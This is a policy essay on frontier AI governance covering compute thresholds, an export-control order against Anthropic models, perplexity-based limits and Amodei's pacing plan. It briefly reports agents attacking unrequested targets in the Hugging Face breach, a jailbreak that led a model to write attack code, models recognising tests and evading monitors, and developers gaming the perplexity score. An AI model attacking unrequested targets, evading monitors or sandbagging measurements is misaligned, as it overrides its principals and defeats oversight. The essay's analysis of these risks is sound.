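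The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. The government could therefore learn about a cluster before learning about the model trained on it. These requirements did not limit what a company could build, and all the figures were provisional until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

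California then wrote the same number into a statute. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

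SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, which a full risk threshold would need. A company must explain in its framework how it will recognise dangerous abilities, but the law lets the company set the capability threshold. The state can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but not for setting the threshold too high.

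New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's definitions closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

### Laws and promises with other triggers

China regulates AI mainly according to how a service might affect its audience. Under the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover research that the company does not offer to the public. Another set of rules, on services that imitate human interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Neither set of rules would require a Chinese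 laboratory to stop because its unreleased model could design a pathogen. This is a serious gap if those laboratories rely on the state to set their thresholds.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies only to its signatories. Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An outside auditor could be a real improvement for a company with a framework as weak as xAI's. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory can abandon it as freely as it can rewrite its own framework.

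| Instrument | What triggers it | Main duties | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Binding; the Commission can fine providers since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Report training plans, security and test results | Ended January 2025 |
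| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish model reports and report incidents; large companies also publish a framework | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| China's interim measures | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Pass a security assessment; register the algorithm | Binding since August 2023 |
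| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |

### Working out a model's training compute

Three figures are enough for a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those used to process a given token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

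Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. Each training token therefore takes about 294 billion FLOP (6 × 49 billion), so the model would reach the EU's threshold after about 34 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ 294 billion) and California's after about 340 trillion. An outsider who knows the number of parameters but not the number of tokens cannot calculate the training compute, so in practice the regulator depends on the provider to report honestly.

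Two models from 2024 show how much a model's design affects the compute needed to train it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was dense, meaning all 405 billion parameters were active for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. If all its parameters had been active, the total would have been about 6 × 10²⁵.

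DeepSeek's model used less than a tenth as much compute as Meta's, but DeepSeek reported that it did better on most of the benchmarks the company ran. The EU's presumption would have covered Meta's model, the weaker of the two on those results, but not DeepSeek's. California's threshold would have covered neither.

### How well compute tracks ability

The gap between those two models came from architecture, and reinforcement learning widens it in another way. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer gives it problems and rewards successful attempts, which can improve its reasoning a great deal for each unit of compute. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, so it should include this training. But the formula above covers one pass over a fixed body of text, so an outsider who relies on it will miss the many attempts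 the model generated and the developer discarded.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, separates ability from compute more sharply. The student model can acquire much of the teacher model's skill with a smaller training run, so its training compute may be far below a threshold that the teacher easily passed.

The compute needed to reach a given ability also falls as algorithms improve. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ just over two years later and 10²⁴ about two years after that. A legislature that wants to keep covering the same ability has to keep lowering its compute threshold, which would bring in more and smaller developers, while one that wants to cover only the leading companies has to raise it.

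The objection that has gained the most force concerns computation done when a model is used. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or sample many answers and keep the best. In a hypothetical example in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) supposes that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass needs only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with these methods. The second model would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds, and Ansari finds that existing compute thresholds impose no duties on computation after training. The user pays for the extra computation with every query, however, which may put the highest performance out of reach for poorly funded attackers.

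Ansari would add controls on how models are used, and rates twenty such controls for readiness. Fifteen use technology that major providers already run, though none would be enough against a capable state that ran the model itself. Fine-tuning also removes controls built into a model. Rules on use would therefore work best for companies that sell access, and worst for open weights.

### The case for a first filter

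Defenders of compute thresholds can concede most of this. Koessler and colleagues wanted compute only to pick out models for closer evaluation, and Ansari accepts it as a "pre-screen". It is acceptable for such a filter to catch some harmless models, since the burden on their developers is testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, and the objections above mostly describe ways a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

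That makes the surrounding law as important as the number. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it can exempt one above it if the provider makes a convincing case. California has no equivalent of designation. If a developer there produced a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, the state would have to amend SB 53 before the law's duties applied. The objections are therefore stronger against California's law than against Europe's. But the Commission needs evidence of a model's abilities or reach before designating it, and much of that evidence appears only after release.

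The obvious alternative is company size. Regulators can read revenue from audited accounts, and a duty that applies to the company covers every model it trains, as well as its security and its internal use of AI. SB 53 uses revenue to decide which developers have its heavier duties. But a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could build a leading model and remain exempt from those duties. Research spending would be a better measure, though a company can spread it across subsidiaries and partners.

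A law could also apply to whichever models rank near the top on benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier in this way, with a one-year cutoff, and the Commission's phrase "most advanced models" is similar. Such a rule would adjust automatically as training became cheaper. But a developer would learn its model's rank only after training, and a model that could help someone build a weapon would no longer be covered once enough rivals had overtaken it, even though it was no safer.

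### The directive on Claude Fable 5

A government can also skip the filter and act on what a model can do. The United States began to prepare for this on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) as Executive Order 14409. The order told officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide the level at which a model counted as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners.

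The state sets this capability threshold, as many supporters of regulation had asked. But only a small group of people can read it, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval before release.

Ten days later, the government compelled a developer anyway, under a different power. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls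 against a particular frontier model.

The order did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack.

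Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no marginal risk. The evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion, but the government has not published a competing analysis. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official made a different complaint, that the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns had damaged trust.

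The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the restrictions entirely. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the withdrawal (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and public access returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

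The US also attached conditions when it lifted the restrictions, according to a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic thus took on duties that no statute places on its competitors.

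The government also restrained OpenAI that month, but by request. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not "optimal". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

The episode shows that a government with the will to act can stop a released model within days, which answers one doubt about legal triggers. But without a written trigger, Anthropic could not have known in advance which finding would bring an order or what repair would lift it. The company was already suing the administration over what it called illegal retaliation, after a dispute about military uses of its models. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy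 group, who accepted that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations but wanted safeguards against "impulse and political favoritism". Anthropic likewise asked for a statutory power to block unsafe releases, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### Congress after the midterm elections

Only Congress can create that power for the whole country, and several members had already tried. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) describes three bills that would give control to different parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models, while a bill from Senator John Kennedy would keep an emergency switch under private control. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the Commerce Department and independent auditors, and is the closest of the three to the proposal from Brundage and colleagues.

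Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will run the committees and can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democrats had already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. It adds that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release.

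Passing such a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least a handful of Republicans would have to agree. That seems possible, because both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have sponsors from both parties. But Trump has opposed binding safety rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. By WilmerHale's figures, the Democrats would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. The Democrats also disagree about whether to license developers, make them liable for harm, or charter them as the government charters banks.

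Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants the government to slow the race, suggests attaching measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. He would start with funding for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which any federal capability threshold would probably depend on. He also thinks that rules on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the theft of model weights might win enough Republican votes to override a veto. These measures would give officials better information about dangerous models, but would not by themselves set the point at which a developer has to stop.

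Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 stays in force because the election does not rescind executive action. The election's clearest effect on binding rules may be to protect state laws. The White House had asked Congress for a national framework that would displace much state regulation, but the National Law Review now considers such a framework far less likely because Democrats generally want federal rules to add to state laws. In early 2027, the general legal triggers for a frontier developer in the United States will therefore still be the states' thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

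## The view that developers should share limits they will not cross

A federal law may be years away, and a developer that waits on its own loses ground to its competitors. Suppose two laboratories are level and each would like three more months to secure its next model. If only one waits, it falls three months behind, but if both wait, they stay level. Each may therefore want the delay and still refuse to go first. Supporters of shared limits want to remove the disadvantage of waiting by holding every leading developer to the same rule.

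OpenAI's leaders say they already face this problem. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that they keep making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Their example is their own pause in September, which they say put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

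A shared rule works only if each company can check that the others obey it, so it needs a quantity that outsiders can measure. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. An international body could inspect the developers and track their use of compute and energy. Three and a half years later, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure of the models themselves.

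### A limit based on how well a model predicts

Pachocki made the proposal on 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks a model's underlying intelligence comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning mostly draw on that intelligence. If so, a measure of prediction should stay informative for longer than a test of any one skill, which soon becomes too easy for models.

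His measure is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. A developer runs the model over text that it did not see in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. If the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or about 0.77. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would score 0.

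OpenAI had tracked this figure internally for years. Pachocki's published values come from the company's own codebase, so they measure how well the models predict code. The percentages below are derived from his figures and give the average (geometric mean) probability that the models assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability for the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
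|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities expected, but unknown |

Small steps in the score compound over a long text. When the score falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability that a model assigns to a 1,000-token passage rises by a factor of about 10⁶⁵.

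In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki also explains why he wants a limit soon. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when, after one upgrade, they began producing answers one after another. He thinks a similar jump could come in pretraining research as early as 2027. Better pretraining would produce better models, which could then find further improvements. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

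The main safety tool at risk is the chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the working that reasoning models write out before they answer and looks for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to recognise tests more often. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They would then agree on the next limit.

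Altman endorsed the proposal at once, and his essay with Brockman builds on it. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models. They also want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

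Neither essay gives a number for the limit. Pachocki expects new abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not say that developers should stop there. The proposal will not restrain any developer until someone sets a first limit and a date, and PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he set neither.

Log-perplexity has two advantages as a basis for negotiation. A developer can calculate it during training and stop the run in time, whereas most tests of dangerous skills come later. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, collects this and other reactions.

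### Comparing one laboratory with another

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that one laboratory's tokenizer, the program that does the dividing, turns a page of code into 1,000 tokens, while a rival's turns the same page into 1,300. The first laboratory's model scores 0.80 and the rival's scores 0.615. The rival looks far more advanced until one adds up the error over the whole page:

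first laboratory: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800

rival: 1,300 × 0.615 = 799.5

The two models predict the page equally well, but an unadjusted limit of 0.70 would require the rival to stop while allowing the first laboratory to continue.

A naive limit on training would put Anthropic much closer to the threshold than OpenAI, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard.

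They are right about the arithmetic. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* divides the total error by a common number of tokens, which in the example gives the rival 799.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.80. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, suggests bits per byte, which divides the total error by the size of the text file. Davidmanheim's complaint is about how to negotiate. He thinks a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why its rule is unfair to them.

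Microsoft has already made one direct comparison, in which its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Suleyman calls this a special case, since Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. A wider agreement would need a text that every developer can use for testing and none has used for training. A neutral body could keep such a text secret and run the tests itself, but it would then need access to unreleased models.

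### What the score misses

Pachocki acknowledges this problem of comparison and three other weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also does not reflect advances outside pretraining. For example, letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its score. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, the score will improve more slowly, but each small improvement will mean a larger increase in intelligence.

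The most damaging of these for a safety limit is that the measure misses later training. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi points out, there is little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from reasoning and other post-training, meaning whatever developers do to a model after pretraining. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, asks whether OpenAI means to leave post-training unrestricted. Pachocki mentions "other measurements", which could cover it, but he does not say what they would be.

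Developers could also manipulate the score. Stein-Perlman thinks it must be easy to make a model predict a little worse while hardly reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim concedes that it would be trivial to sabotage a model's performance on a given dataset, but he thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

The score can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a study of small language models, finds that the measure can rank an overconfident model below weaker ones. For example, a model might choose between two answers, be right 90% of the time and always be 99.9% sure. The measure penalizes its rare errors so heavily that its log-perplexity is 0.69. A model that is right only 80% of the time, and is always 80% sure, scores a better (lower) 0.50. In a safety agreement, the more accurate model would wrongly appear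 further from the limit.

It is also unclear how much the score explains. Public models that predict text better tend to do better on benchmarks. But everything about OpenAI's models has been improving at the same time, so thezvi doubts that the fall in log-perplexity fully explains their performance in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data.

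These doubts make it hard to choose a number, since a limit of 0.70 might come too late or needlessly early, but they are a much weaker reason to keep the scores secret. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to track and hopes other companies will publish theirs. Even scores that cannot be compared between laboratories would show whether each laboratory's progress is speeding up.

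Stein-Perlman also objects to any limit on what a trained model can do, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while they waited, and the next step could be very large once the limit was raised. He would prefer caps on compute or, as his second choice, delays before deployment. Amodei's plan includes such a delay.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions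 of dollars in damage.

In 2023 he saw little sense in calls for a pause, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could learn little about alignment from them. Current models do show such behaviour. He thinks that if developers gained even a year or two before AI reached critical levels and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

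His first step is for each company to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-level access who check whether it follows its stated practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. The evaluators could also tell each company whether its rivals were keeping to any shared limit. After that, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

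Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei accepts that some coordination will need government support, but he wants companies to start setting standards together while legislation is pending. Altman agrees, saying in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin.

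On 30 November, a few hours before the OpenAI essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The new plan goes further, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

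1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. They must also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
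3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. For 60 to 90 days, nobody may use a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the period.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delay would give people time to study each new model before it began to shape the next one.

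A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year in which each model helps build the next, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26, although Amodei says it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* points out this difference and reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold for automated research.

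The rule would limit how many steps developers take but not how large each step is. Older models could keep helping with research during the wait. Somebody would also have to decide whether a new model was "much more capable", since a company could avoid the wait by calling it a minor update.

The fifth principle is the closest to Pachocki's proposal. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, and he would have a qualified agency, such as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, set the thresholds. This fits the purpose of pacing, which is to let safety catch up. A compute cap restrains careful and careless developers equally, and it restrains both less each year as algorithms improve. Under a capability threshold, a developer may continue as soon as its safeguards are good enough. But the threshold depends on reliable tests, and an inspector can apply it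 only to a model that is at least partly trained, whereas a compute cap can stop a training run before it starts.

Amodei gives no values for his thresholds either. thezvi criticises Anthropic for preferring tests of capability to perplexity without naming a concrete alternative.

Amodei and OpenAI differ most on enforcement. Altman and Brockman write of shared standards among developers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that everyone complies. His plan is therefore as much an argument for legal triggers as for shared limits. A law may still be hard to enforce. In a commentary on the plan, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but expects that a company could easily write one that met the requirements but not their spirit. Embedded evaluators have so far not received the same access as employees,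 partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

### A common floor based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to work out where a shared threshold should lie. They propose a minimum trigger for every developer and a common way of testing for it, though any company could set a stricter trigger. At present, a company with a weak trigger can claim to meet much the same commitments as its rivals, which puts pressure on them to weaken their own triggers. A shared minimum would reduce that pressure.

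For cyberattacks, they take their expected-harm calculation (attempts × probability of success × harm per success) and adjust the AI-enabled harm for the way the developer releases the model:

harm under a given release = exposure × harm under public access

Exposure is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower if the developer vets its customers, and it can be higher than 1 if the model's weights are open.

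On the paper's central assumptions, including the $500 billion estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime, exposure to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview would have to fall to about 1.5% to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.015). A developer that vetted its customers and cut exposure to 5% would still add more than $3 billion. To stay below $500 million, it would have to cut exposure to about 0.74%.

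These numbers are very rough. If cybercrime cost $100 billion a year instead, an exposure of about 7.5% would keep the damage below $1 billion. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which counts the damage from a single incident, while the paper adds up the damage from a year's attacks. Anterola and colleagues also chose the exposure factors themselves. They are confident that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion in damage across the whole range of cybercrime estimates, but whether vetted access would cause less than that depends on the assumptions.

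Their actual trigger is therefore based on the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, rather than on dollars. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the entire attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. No model had managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

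Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. Two successes in ten are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But even one success shows that the rate is above zero, so the number of attempts affects which models cross the line. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 20. Models also succeed more often when they can use more tokens. The paper therefore proposes fixing both the number of attempts and the token budget in advance.

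Because leading models passed this floor in the spring of 2026, the paper adds higher floors, one for models that find and exploit real software flaws on their own and another for models that carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets. An outside tester could already check some of this. No authority can yet punish a company for ignoring a common floor, but the paper suggests that the European code of practice or a successor to SB 53 could make this possible.

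The same method yields no number for biological weapons. Researchers studying cybercrime have surveys of losses and a simulated network in which to measure success, but Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too thin to fill in the formula. As a made-up example, suppose that the yearly chance of a successful attack with AI's help could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and that the attack could kill anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million people. The expected toll would be between one death every ten years and 100,000 deaths a year. No regulator could defend a threshold based on that range. The exercise still helps identify which evidence is missing.

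For automated AI research, the paper uses the rate of progress instead of an estimate of harm, because faster research could make many dangers worse without leading to any particular one. An evaluator would choose a measure of AI capability, work out its past trend and test whether a new model breaks that trend. Log-perplexity might be one such measure. If a capability index had risen by 10 points a year for several years and then rose by 10 points in six months, for example, developers might have crossed the threshold. The paper finds that a floor of this kind already covers the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use. Because a break in the trend shows up only once the faster-improving models exist, the test can detect the first jump but would not prevent it.

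### The case for a halt

Some critics object that developers would keep training stronger models while they negotiated. Davidmanheim thinks that, with so much uncertain and at risk, developers should start by halting all training until everyone has agreed on the rules. A halt would require developers to have a limit before they continued, whereas Pachocki's plan lets them continue until they reach a limit that nobody has yet set.

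Stein-Perlman adds a reason to doubt any limit that lifts when developers reach a milestone. He says that even if it were safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, and nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers who applied their milestone honestly would stay stopped for a long time, while the others would resume on weak evidence.

A halt also has supporters in Congress. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The article also reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan will not stop the most dangerous advances.

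Amodei replies that a pause is both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are very great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi notes that Amodei does not explain why he believes developers can build it safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. Nor does Amodei say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Such a pause would also bind authoritarian rivals, so his only remaining objections would be the lost benefits and his confidence in safety.

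Amodei's best argument for pacing is that current models can teach researchers a great deal about alignment. This also supports a halt, because researchers could study existing models without training stronger ones. But they would learn less over time if the worst problems appear only in more capable models, and waiting would harm people whom better medicine might have saved.

A halt has practical problems as well. Researchers would keep discovering better algorithms during it, so the first models trained afterward could be far stronger than the last ones trained before. A ban on superintelligence would also require a test for it, so supporters of the Casar and Sanders bill would have to choose a capability threshold too and would face the same measurement difficulties. A ban on every large training run could use a compute threshold instead.

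### Whether incumbents would write the rules

Other critics distrust the companies behind these proposals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules designed for developers who can afford large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. His comments appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion column, claims that the auditors would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could then hold back its competitors.

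Parts of Amodei's plan do not fit that account. His rules would apply only to frontier companies. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. In 2023, OpenAI likewise opposed licences and audits for models below a significant level of capability.

The design of a limit also affects who gains from it. If every developer has to stop at the same score, the leader gives up the most, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. A waiting period before each new generation delays everyone equally, so the leader keeps most of its advantage. The objection is therefore stronger against Amodei's waiting period than against Pachocki's common limit.

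An exemption for small companies ends when one of them reaches the frontier, and that company then faces costs that its larger rivals can bear more easily. A developer can also unintentionally bias a rule in its own favour, as the tokenizer problem shows. Anthropic would have been at a disadvantage under a simple per-token limit, and it had to rely on outsiders and OpenAI's own staff to point out the correction. A public agency could reduce these problems by choosing the measure, licensing the auditors, and excluding auditors with a financial stake in any developer.

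Le Pogam distrusts the agency too. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does propose that officials follow a defined administrative process when they block a model, which the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 in June lacked. How well such a process would restrain officials depends on details Amodei has not yet given, such as who appoints the agency's leaders and whether a developer can challenge a decision in court.

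## The view that slowing down would hand the lead to rivals

An American law or an agreement among American companies would not bind developers in China. If the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI, and the slowdown would not have made anyone safer.

In September 2026, President Trump dismissed calls to slow down with the words "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). His former AI adviser, David Sacks, said the American lead was only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

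Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made a similar argument for years. In 2018, he told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an August 2026 essay cited by Rendall and colleagues, he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An industry-wide slowdown would instead slow American innovation. Meta would also gain from lighter regulation, but that does not make the argument wrong.

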